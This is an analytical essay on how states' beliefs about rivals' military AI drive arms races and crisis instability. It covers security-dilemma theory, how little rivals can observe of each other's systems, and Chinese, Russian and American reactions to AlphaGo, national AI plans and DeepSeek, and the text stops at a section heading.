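# How perceived advantage in military AI drives arms races and crisis instability

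## Arms races, security dilemmas and military AI: the background

Military rivals can follow one another's budgets, speeches and contracts for artificial intelligence (AI), but they see far less of how well the resulting systems work. A government may therefore overestimate its rival's AI, or mistake systems built for other reasons for preparations to attack it. If it then rushes its own systems into service, it gives the rival the same reasons for alarm, and both end up fielding software that they have tested less than they would have liked. In a crisis, each may overestimate how fast the other can act or how accurately it can strike, which makes waiting look dangerous and the crisis harder to contain. Each of these steps is shaped by perceived advantage, which is the lead that a state believes it or its rival has in military AI, whether or not that lead exists.

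No single work sets out the whole chain from perceived advantage in military AI to arms races and crisis instability, which is a synthesis of research on misperception, arms races, nuclear stability and military AI. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), comes closest. It covers the difficulty of judging forces that depend on software, the pressure to cut testing short, and the trouble that autonomous systems could cause in a crisis. Scholars developed the underlying theory for armies, fleets and missiles, and have extended it to machine learning mostly by analogy. On nuclear forces, Michael Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries have barely begun to adopt AI and that the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist.

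### Military AI and machine learning

Military AI means AI that armed forces use for intelligence, targeting, command, cyber operations, logistics or autonomous weapons. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) defines AI by function, as systems that do what normally takes human intelligence, with varying degrees of autonomy. Horowitz points out that what counts as AI under such definitions changes over time. Once computers could beat people at chess, people began to call that programming rather than AI. *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (Black, 2025) follows Britain's Defence AI Strategy in treating AI as a family of general-purpose technologies, comparable to the combustion engine or the semiconductor. Intelligence services cannot count AI the way they count missiles, because it is built into so many other systems.

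Most of the current interest is in machine learning, in which software adjusts itself to patterns in data instead of following a long list of if-then rules that people wrote by hand. In supervised learning, people label the data first (this image shows a tank, that one a lorry), while in unsupervised learning the algorithm looks for groupings without labels. Deep learning can do either, using neural networks, which are large webs of simple computing units whose connections change during training.

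Several such systems are in service in 2026. The US military's Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled tool for managing the battlefield, has more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official quoted in September in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* reports (Croxton, 2026), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Logistics is a less visible use. During the Iran war, technical experts embedded with US Transportation Command staff helped them prototype dozens of applications (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). CNAS (2025) lists AI-enabled targeting tools and autonomous drones in conflicts from Ukraine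 to the Red Sea. Autonomy in drones is fairly new. In September 2024, human pilots still flew most drones in Ukraine over radio links that the enemy could jam, Scharre told an economics conference (2024, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*). The Belfer Center repeats an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028.

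Good performance in one of these settings may not carry over to another. A model trained to find vehicles in clear desert imagery may fail when snow, camouflage or a different sensor changes its input, because its training did not cover those conditions. CNAS describes machine-learning systems as often unreliable and brittle outside the narrow context they were designed for, and as deceptively capable, sometimes beating humans in the laboratory and then failing badly in the field. War makes this worse because the enemy deliberately changes its behaviour and some of the most important events have hardly ever happened. For example, there have been too few real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, so developers would have to simulate them.

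Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, traces errors to flawed training data, the algorithm, or the user's reading of the result, so even a sound model can mislead a commander who misunderstands its output. An operator can in principle verify that a machine has identified a tank correctly, but *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, finds that the usual indicators of reliability help least when a system produces plans and predictions. Success in one campaign is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in the next, both for its owner and for a rival watching.

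### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of why peaceful states arm against each other. No higher authority protects states, so they protect themselves, and many of the steps they take make other states less secure. For example, a navy large enough to guard a country's shipping can also blockade another country's coast.

To show when states will hold back, Jervis uses the Stag Hunt, a game that he takes from Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, that hunter gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Let staying stand for restraint and running off for arming. Write R for a state's payoff when both sides hold back, T when it arms alone, P when both arm, and S when it holds back and the other arms. The order of preference is R > T > P > S, so mutual restraint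 is everyone's first choice. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint pays only when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

With illustrative values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a state should hold back if it thinks the rival more likely than not to do the same. If the state believes falling behind would be a disaster, so that S drops to −3, it must be more than five-sixths sure that the rival will hold back before restraint makes sense. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. In the AI chain, overestimating the rival's capability lowers S, and overestimating its hostility lowers p.

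Jervis then names two variables that make the dilemma milder or more severe. One is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The balance has a spending side, which matters most for arms races, and a timing side, which matters most for crises. The spending question is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If 50 cents is enough, a $100 million build-up leads to a $50 million reply, then $25 million in return, and total spending levels off at $200 million. If it takes $1.20, each round is larger than the one before. The timing question is whether a state does better to strike first with the forces it already has or to absorb the other side's attack.

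The other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. When they can, peaceful states can recognise one another, an aggressor's build-up gives warning, and governments can agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack. Jervis combines the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises tend to become wars | The dilemma remains, but states may be able to meet their security needs together |
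| **Offensive and defensive forces differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; build-ups give warning | Doubly stable |

Offensive and defensive uses of military AI are mostly hard to tell apart. Software that recognises vehicles can spot an invading column or pick targets for an invasion, and logistics software can supply an advance as readily as a defensive line. Jervis counted as defensive anything that can keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land, such as fortifications and warning systems. A short-range interceptor drone comes close to that description, but engineers could load a version of its guidance code into a longer-range aircraft, and no satellite photograph would show the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the related problem that research on AI that protects against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offensive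 capabilities.

It is much less clear whether AI favours offence or defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that writers use "offence-defence balance" to refer to relative spending, extent of damage, vulnerability or difficulty, and these measures can give different answers. For war more broadly, the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) breaks the question into contests such as hiding against finding and cyber offence against cyber defence. It advises the US military to use AI for mass, deception, decentralised command and cyber resilience, which would be odd advice if AI simply favoured whoever is searching for targets. The balance probably differs from one mission to the next and will keep changing.

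Leaders will act on their beliefs about the military balance even if they cannot verify them. Jervis stressed that decision-makers respond to the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual vulnerability, and he noted that views of the balance were wrong before both world wars. Perceived advantage can shape policy more when the true balance is unknown.

*Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato, 2026) gives these variables less weight. It argues that great powers always face the dilemma, that it almost always makes them compete, and that structural realism (the theory that the absence of world government drives state behaviour) explains this better than offence-defence theory does. On this view, the United States and China would compete over military AI even if each judged the other's systems perfectly, though misperception could still make the competition more expensive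 or more dangerous.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

The spiral model describes how two states that want only security come to see each other as aggressive. Each government knows that its own weapons are for protection and assumes that the other side knows this too. When the other side objects or arms in reply, the government therefore infers aggression rather than fear, and arms further. The other side reasons in the same way. Jervis also thought that governments tend to exaggerate how far others' actions are aimed at them, which would feed the spiral.

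In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of this model but finds a gap in Jervis's reasoning. If a government cannot tell from a build-up whether its rival is frightened or greedy (Glaser's word for a state that wants to expand for reasons other than security), then the build-up should not make it think worse of the rival. Glaser draws an answer from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. If the government thinks its rival might already feel safe, the build-up is some evidence of greed, because a peaceful state that feels safe has less reason to arm.

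Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a government sees a 20 percent chance that its rival is greedy. It also thinks that greedy states arm 90 percent of the time and peaceful ones 60 percent, because some peaceful states feel safe enough not to. If the rival then arms, the government's estimate of that chance rises to about 27 percent (0.18 divided by 0.66). If peaceful states also armed 90 percent of the time, the estimate would stay at 20 percent. Spirals can therefore occur even when governments reason well, though stupidity or bias would make them faster. A government that underestimates how frightening its own AI programme looks will set the 60 percent figure too low and read too much into its rival's response.

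In the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive. Concessions encourage it to demand more, restraint invites attack, and the right response is to be strong and look determined. The two models therefore recommend nearly opposite policies for what may look like the same behaviour. Firmness deepens a frightened state's fear, while reassuring a greedy state may bring on the war it was meant to prevent. Glaser (2024) applies this distinction to China and Russia in *Fear Factor*, arguing that if they are greedy, the standard prescription is for the United States to strengthen its military advantages and communicate its resolve, but if they are insecure, the solution is not so simple.

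Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, in an essay for Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), report the criticism that the two models divide states too sharply. A state may believe that it can be safe only by expanding at others' expense, and Jervis himself came to argue that a state could be both greedy and insecure, or differ from one issue to another. In military AI, then, showing that a government has overestimated its rival's systems does not show that it was wrong to arm, because the rival may still be aggressive.

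### Crisis stability and second-strike capability

A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first, though war can still happen. Horowitz describes a broader idea, strategic stability, as a condition in which war happens only if someone deliberately chooses it, and nobody feels pushed into it by fear that the other side will strike first.

That fear produces pre-emptive attack, launched because the attacker believes an enemy strike is imminent. Preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though no enemy strike is imminent. Crisis stability is mainly about pre-emption. Overestimating a rival's AI could lead to either kind of attack. A government that expects to be hopelessly behind in five years has a motive for preventive war, while one that thinks the rival's software could find and destroy its forces tonight has a motive to pre-empt.

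A state whose missiles can be destroyed on the ground is tempted to launch them early. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, removes that temptation, since an attacker faces destruction in return and the defender can wait. Jervis argued that it works like an advantage for the defence even though neither side can protect its cities. Both sides can have it at once, it is fairly cheap, and it holds up against a wide range of enemy forces. Submarine-launched missiles came nearest to his ideal because they are of little use against the other side's submarines. Hunting submarines takes separate forces, which a peaceful state could choose not to build. Jervis acknowledged that rivalry over anything short of the homeland would continue, with security dilemmas of its own.

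Horowitz argues that a nuclear-armed state's willingness to hand decisions to AI depends mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate. A state that doubts its deterrent has more reason to risk relying on fast, poorly understood software, and its beliefs about a rival's AI can cause that doubt.

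## What rivals see of each other's military AI and how they have reacted

Most of what a government can collect about a rival's military AI concerns the rival's intentions, and little of it shows how often a system fails or whether troops have made it part of how they fight. Since 2014, Chinese, Russian and American officials and military writers have reacted mainly to announcements, purchases and civilian breakthroughs.

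### What outsiders can and cannot observe

| Visible sign | What it can tell an outsider | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Budgets** | How much a government plans to spend on programmes it labels as AI | AI spending inside other programmes, and what the money bought |
| **Procurement notices** | What a military wants and which firms might supply it | Whether anyone delivered it, and whether it works |
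| **Doctrine and military journals** | How officers expect to fight with AI | Whether units train or fight that way |
| **Leaders' speeches** | How high AI stands among political priorities | How far the armed forces have followed |
| **Civilian breakthroughs** | What a country's engineers can do on a public task | Whether the military can obtain the technology and adapt it |
| **Use in war** | That a system did something useful against one enemy | Its error rate, how much people helped it, and how it would do against a different enemy |

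Procurement notices can leave rivals unsure what a military's AI can do. In November 2024 China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. Reuters reviewed Chinese patents, tenders and research papers but could not establish whether any company had filled the order (Taipei Times, 2025). Chinese state media had published pictures of armed robot dogs in earlier drills, but a foreign analyst could not tell from the tender and the pictures what the robots could do without a handler nearby.

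*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviewed more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-linked journals between January 2024 and July 2025. Many of the articles discuss using AI to speed up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The army's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, ran one or two pieces a month on the subject. The RAND team warns that academic articles, too, may not represent what units actually do, and it added press reports of real applications as a partial check.

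Translation can also mislead. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across most tasks, or general-purpose AI. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argued from Chinese policy documents that AGI had become central to the country's strategy. The translator of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a *PLA Daily* article, objects that much of Johnson's evidence better fits general-purpose AI. An analyst who wrongly reads the phrase as AGI mistakes a plan to spread ordinary software through the economy for a race to build superhuman machines.

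Reliability is harder still to judge from outside. For *Battlefield Singularity*, an early CNAS study of Chinese military AI, Kania (2017) drew on media reports, academic articles, technical journals and patents, and concluded that such sources could not show how sophisticated the reported advances were. Wang and colleagues did find PLA writers complaining of scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who do not understand AI. But these complaints are ambiguous evidence, since an officer who wants money for data collection has reason to stress the shortage.

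Rivals can count each other's ships and missiles more easily than their AI systems, and can infer more from the count. They can photograph a destroyer in the yard, follow its sea trials and see how many sister ships are in port. Ships of one class perform roughly alike, and building another takes years. But engineers can copy working software onto a thousand machines in an afternoon, and an update can change how all of them perform without any visible sign.

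Suppose an analyst correctly counts 100 attack drones but does not know whether their software finds its target 20 or 60 percent of the time. The drones could score anywhere from 20 to 60 hits. A rival with only 50 drones but software that works 60 percent of the time would expect 30 hits, so the smaller force could be stronger. Even the 60 percent rate would hold only in conditions like those of the test. Similarly, a Chinese analyst can learn a good deal about adoption from the Pentagon's published count of Maven users, but almost nothing about how often Maven mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher.

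Rivals can learn more about each other's military AI from wars than from any of these documents. In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) compare wars to scientific experiments that either support or upset what militaries believe about fighting, and note that great powers study limited wars closely even when they take no part. A Chinese military textbook, for example, traces the growth of American drone strikes from Afghanistan and Iraq onwards, until they made up a third of all US strikes. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that regional wars probably speed up military AI competition by showing rivals what the technology can do and by spreading it. They say their probabilities concern the direction of the effect, not its size.

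Watching a war from the outside is still a poor way to judge a military system. Observers see only what one crew did with it against one enemy, and the owner decides which videos to release. Puranen and Kukkola find that many Russian military scholars treat Ukraine as a showcase for AI in drones, air defence, electronic warfare and command. Yet the same article describes AI as so far "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" of that war. When human pilots still fly most of the drones, a rival can easily attribute the pilots' skill to the software.

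AI systems may soon do some of the work of interpreting rivals' signals. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the PLA wants systems that process huge volumes of open-source data to support strategic decisions. CSET advises American officials to rethink how they send military signals, because a model's summary may change the meaning of a message that a Chinese diplomat would understand.

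### The Third Offset, AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In late 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset Strategy, a programme to preserve America's military lead through AI, robotics and autonomous systems. Chinese strategists understood that it was aimed at China. PLA researchers followed it closely, as Kania documents, and worried about a "technological surprise attack" if their own forces did not keep pace. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, said, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" The PLA had fallen behind when information technology changed warfare, and its officers feared that AI would open a second "generational gap".

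The second shock was AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in May 2017. Chinese censors forbade websites to stream the match against Ke live. Kania (2017) observes in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the PLA has usually drawn its lessons from other countries' wars, but this time a game shaped its thinking. The PLA held high-level seminars on AlphaGo's success. Chinese officers have long compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. They reasoned that if a program could out-plan the best human player, a program descended from it might out-plan a general.

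That inference has obvious weaknesses. Go players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and AlphaGo could improve by playing itself repeatedly, but a commander has none of these advantages. Still, the Chinese officers were judging where the technology was heading, and AlphaGo was real evidence on that narrower question because it had found tactics that human players had not discovered.

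Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University who designed its first large-scale computer wargaming system, argued that falling behind in AI would be worse than falling behind in tanks. An army can catch up in machinery by buying newer equipment, and in information technology by working at it for years. But Hu wrote of AI, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up." A war might start before the side that is behind can close the gap. This is the fear of being the only side to hold back, which makes restraint hardest to choose in Jervis's Stag Hunt.

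Chinese military writers took AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind built to play Go, as a measure of American national strength. *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao's 2025 Columbia University dissertation, finds that they treated DeepMind's abilities as a signal of US power in AI. It concludes that they viewed private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities" (quoted in Patell and Guest, 2026). Patell and Guest's paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, adds that a rival may believe a government and its AI companies have close ties even where the ties are loose.

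The belief had some basis, because the Pentagon does buy from such firms. In 2025 it announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Chinese officers may also have been generalising from their own government's "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving private advances into the armed forces, and assumed that Americans do the same with less publicity. As a result, an American company can alarm the PLA even if no American official intended it to.

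In October 2016 the White House published a national strategic plan for AI research, one of the Obama administration's three AI reports. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). It called for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Its short military passages mention support for command decisions, wargaming and simulation, and defence equipment, and make military-civil integration one of the plan's six main tasks.

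### What 140 Chinese articles say about the United States

The officers quoted so far might be unrepresentative. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers a broader sample of 140 articles, published from 1988 to 2022 and totalling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. These are all the articles in CNKI, China's largest academic database, with the words for both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics attached to military institutes, universities and companies. The study combined a reading of each article with word counts and a list of the words that most often came just before and after "USA", both produced with a Chinese program called Weiciyun.

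Ninety of the 140 articles, or 64 percent, mention the United States. Its name is among the 20 most frequent words in the collection and appears more often than those of all other countries combined, with Russia next. The phrases it appears in tend to be about watching and borrowing, such as "American research", "the US publishes" and "the US proposes". This attention goes back to the first article, from 1988, which described American decision-support software and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Very few articles followed until 2015 and 2016, when the Third Offset and AlphaGo arrived and the number began to climb. The most cited and downloaded article, which Hu co-wrote, explains how AlphaGo works and what armies might do with the technology.

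On the whole, these writers admire American AI, think that China's military lags behind, and want to catch up. *The US Factor* contrasts this with the popular American claim that China has already won. The paper bases its finding on reading and quoting articles, and does not count how many mention catching up and how many mention overtaking. There is also evidence that some in China aim to overtake the United States. Kania found in 2017 that the PLA meant to do so in AI and thought China was close to succeeding. Puranen and Kukkola describe Chinese scholars who see AI as a chance to "leap" from a trailing to a leading position. Wang and colleagues quote a professor at China's National University of Defense Technology who wrote in 2025 of creating a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries, this time presumably in China's favour.

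These accounts can all be right, because a military can think it is behind today and plan to be ahead in 2040. Americans will therefore describe a more confident rival if they quote China's plans than if they quote its anxious self-assessments. The sample stops in 2022, before the recent run of strong Chinese models, so Chinese writers may have grown more confident since.

The method also favors enthusiasts, because people who write articles with "intelligent" and "military" in the title mostly believe in the subject. Nearly all of them call for urgent action. Two dissenters, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned in 2022 that adopting AI in haste could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Some of the enthusiasts also had a commercial interest. One of the most emphatic calls to catch up came from an engineer at China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned supplier of military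 electronics.

### Russian writers see more threat than opportunity

Puranen and Kukkola compared Russian and Chinese military writing from January 2014 to October 2024. They drew seven "core assumptions" about AI from the Russian texts and six from the Chinese. Writers in both countries expect AI to speed up command, put large numbers of autonomous machines on the battlefield and give an advantage to whoever masters it first. They treat American command networks as the benchmark and fear falling behind the United States.

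Chinese and Russian writers draw different conclusions from the fear. Chinese writers tend to think that AI will transform warfare, and that a country that adopts it early could challenge American dominance even if only a small part of its forces had converted. Russian writers mostly fit AI into older ideas about information superiority, deterrence and sovereignty. Some claim that it could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective. Russian writers also worry that AI could make disarming strikes on nuclear forces feasible, and hope that it might give Russia a cheap way to counter opponents it cannot outspend. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China's position as a rising power may explain why its writers see AI first as an opportunity.

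Vladimir Putin's best-known remark on AI, from September 2017, is that whoever leads in it will rule the world. Most Western readers took this as a message to the West. The analyst Julien Nocetti, cited by Puranen and Kukkola, reads it as a response to the Chinese plan of that summer. If Nocetti is right, then within a year of an American research plan, China had issued a plan that borrowed from it and Putin had responded to the Chinese plan, so both countries were reacting to a rival's plans rather than its weapons.

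### American reactions, from the 2017 plan to DeepSeek

American commentators began reacting to China's plans within months. Axios (2017) reported in December that the Go defeats had given China its "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending more on science and defence in 1957. It predicted that China would spend "much, much more" than the United States on AI research, but acknowledged that no comprehensive figures existed. Others soon called the Chinese plan a Sputnik moment for Washington, according to the South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*.

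A later American study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), went further into the procurement record, examining the PLA's AI contracts and the civilian firms behind them. It presents the effort as part of a drive to outmatch rivals in future wars. Contracts are better evidence than speeches because they commit money, but they show only what the PLA ordered, not how the products perform.

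In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that made Americans doubt they were ahead. The investor Marc Andreessen called it a Sputnik moment. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, fear that China had caught up wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent in a day. An article in American Affairs argues that people overstated DeepSeek's technical advances, and that the alarm mainly showed how complacent Americans had been about China's lag. By July The Washington Times (2025) was reporting that policymakers were slowly admitting how little they knew about activity inside private laboratories at home and abroad.

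As with AlphaGo, a private company published a civilian system, and people in the other country read it as a measure of national power. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report on Chinese AI, argues that the Communist Party erases the boundaries between state, military and private sector and treats advanced models as instruments of great-power competition. DeepSeek's case offers some support for this, since the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* traces the company's technology in PLA procurement. But DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a Chinese defence contractor could build on them without the company's help. The PLA's use of a model shows that the PLA finds it useful, but is weaker evidence of who directs the laboratory that made it.

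### Did a rival's progress change policy?

Many officials and officers cite a rival's AI, but to show that the rival's progress changed what a government did, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. Only Xiao seriously attempts this, applying the synthetic control method to more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. The method compares the real series with a weighted mix of cases that the event should not have affected, chosen so that the mix tracks the real series before the event. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Xiao found that AlphaGo caused a significant rise in the PLA's publications on military AI.

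This surge in articles is good evidence that a foreign breakthrough redirected attention. But articles are easy to produce, and more of them does not necessarily mean more weapons. The estimate is also reliable only if everything else that happened in 2016, including the Third Offset and worldwide excitement about deep learning, affected the comparison series too.

The claim that AlphaGo produced the 2017 national plan is weaker. The plan appeared two months after Ke Jie's defeat, and the South China Morning Post wrote "Coincidence? Perhaps" of the timing. That is very little time to draft a strategy with targets out to 2030. The match against Lee came 16 months before the plan, which is long enough, but Chinese interest in AI was already growing by then. In 2015, Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, was lobbying for a state "China Brain" project, and an industrial plan from May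 of that year covered robotics and intelligent manufacturing. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. In August 2016, two months before the White House plan, a Chinese five-year science plan called for progress in AI.

The arguments inside China were not all about rivals either. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, argued for a new national effort on the basis of China's social needs and the spread of data, and the science ministry later adopted "AI 2.0" as a major project. Research output also shows no clear sign of a sudden reaction to rivals. China passed the United States in AI papers in 2014 or 2015, depending on how one counts joint work, according to *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023). *A Quantitative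 History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) finds very stable exponential growth in both countries, without the bend one would expect if a single shock had transformed Chinese research. The papers are mostly civilian, however, so military priorities could have changed without affecting these counts.

American influence is clearer in the plan's contents. Some analysts found close similarities between the Chinese and American documents, from their broad aims to individual recommendations. Chinese leaders would probably have published an AI strategy anyway, but the American one gave them a model and perhaps a reason to hurry. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese AI policy has since moved in cycles with the country's view of its relative technological strength and its economic position. This supports the idea that perceived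 advantage still plays a role, though they study the balance between control and growth in AI policy as a whole, of which the PLA's programmes are only a part.

In other cases, advocates seem to cite rivals more as a supporting argument for their own programmes. Kania warned that the branches of the PLA might use the leadership's enthusiasm for AI to compete with one another for resources. A briefing in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* lists the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia among the countries with national AI strategies. An advocate could use a list that long to justify almost any programme by arguing that everyone else had one.

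In 2020 Putin called AI a military priority for countering American and NATO advantages. AI became a priority of the state arms programme in 2021, and the defence ministry produced a concept for its use in 2022. This sequence is consistent with a reaction to the West. But Putin would have had reason to present the programme as a response to the West whatever its origins, and his statement does not show what Russia would have bought had it not seen the West as ahead.

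DeepSeek released R1 too late to explain the American policies that people often connect with it. In November 2024, two months before the release, a congressional commission on China had already recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China were even older. R1 gave supporters of both a vivid example. The Pentagon issued a new AI strategy in 2026, but by then it had many other reasons to do so.

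The US chip controls are the strongest case of a policy adopted in response to a rival's AI. Williams (2025) writes that competition with China over AI has prompted a change in US policy since 2022, and *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* holds that stories about China winning the race helped to motivate the controls. Xiao explains their timing differently. In Xiao's model, states tend to impose sanctions when they are about to lose their leverage, and the United States restricted semiconductors as China came closer to making its own. On that account, the United States might have acted at the same time even if China's military AI programme had been much less impressive.

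## How estimates of military AI become too high and drive up spending

A government that spends more because of a rival's military AI may be responding to a real threat, but it may also have overestimated the technology in general, the rival's systems, or its own. These errors have different causes and do not all affect spending in the same direction.

Governments overrate the technology when they expect more of military AI than anyone's systems can deliver. This makes any gap between two rivals look larger than it is, even to a government that has counted both sides' systems correctly. Suppose one army has 20 robotic vehicles and its rival has 30. If each vehicle is worth one tank in battle, the first army is behind by the equivalent of 10 tanks. If its generals believe each vehicle is worth five tanks, they will think they are behind by 50.

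Much of this optimism comes from watching civilian AI succeed, as Chinese officers did with AlphaGo. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) argues that companies have plenty of data, many chances to train a system, and laws that bind everyone they deal with, while armies at war can count on none of these. Lindsay cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel advising on the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas wrote that programmers would have to guess at the characteristics of Soviet missiles and decoys, some of which the Soviets could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions beforehand. The US military often repaired faulty software in the field, sometimes flying programmers out to ships by helicopter, but a nuclear missile war would be over in 30 to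 90 minutes, too soon for such repairs.

A government overrates its rival's military AI when it believes the rival has more systems, or better ones, than it does. Secrecy makes this mistake easy, and worst-case planning has much the same effect even without a mistake. In the earlier example, 100 drones have software that finds its target either 20 or 60 percent of the time. If an analyst puts the chance of the higher rate at 20 percent, the drones should score 28 hits on average. A cautious commander who accepts that estimate may still buy enough defences for 60 hits, because buying too few could mean defeat. The rival then sees an army preparing for more than twice as many hits as its drones would probably score.

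Demonstrations can also mislead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* cites a warning from the AI expert Missy Cummings that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that its rivals might then spend heavily to copy abilities that nobody can achieve. Observers can misjudge real machines too. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that China's military parade of September 2025 prominently featured unmanned ground vehicles, drones and autonomous combat aircraft. Spectators could not tell from the parade how well these machines would work without people.

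A government that overrates its own military AI may spend more on it because it looks like a bargain, or less because it feels so far ahead that it stops worrying about its rival. Foreign analysts may also take the government's boasts at face value and raise their own estimates of its AI.

### From hype to calibration

Opinions of a technology tend to change as people gain experience with it. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a life cycle based on the difference between a technology's perceived and actual effectiveness.

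When a technology is first hyped, people think it is more effective than it is. Robert Fulton was trying to sell the submarine to the British government in the first decade of the nineteenth century, more than a hundred years before German submarines matched the idea at the start of the First World War. Hype does little harm if a technology disappoints before anyone fields it. But if a military does field it, its operators may fall into automation bias, trusting a machine more than they should. In 2003, false confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to friendly fire. Horowitz also cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and people who had it did worse than those who didn't. They missed events it failed to flag and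 followed its bad advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

Disappointment and accidents can then produce a trust gap, in which perceived effectiveness falls below actual effectiveness. Union generals in the American Civil War kept using muzzle-loading guns although breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature, which probably hurt their army's performance. In a survey from almost a decade ago, soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities. With more knowledge and experience, expectations finally match performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

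Horowitz mostly applies the cycle to a military's view of its own tools, but the cycle may also help explain why two rivals can each think the other is ahead. An army sees its own systems fail in trials and loses faith in them. It knows its rival's systems mostly from announcements and parades, so it rarely sees the failures that would lower its opinion of them.

The life cycle is a conceptual model, and Horowitz does not measure where military AI stands on it. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype. AI also has many uses that will mature at different speeds, so a military could have a realistic view of image recognition and still expect too much of software that plans campaigns. Horowitz sees the most danger when enthusiasm leads a military to deploy an algorithm that still has serious reliability problems.

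### Does the Chinese military overrate AI?

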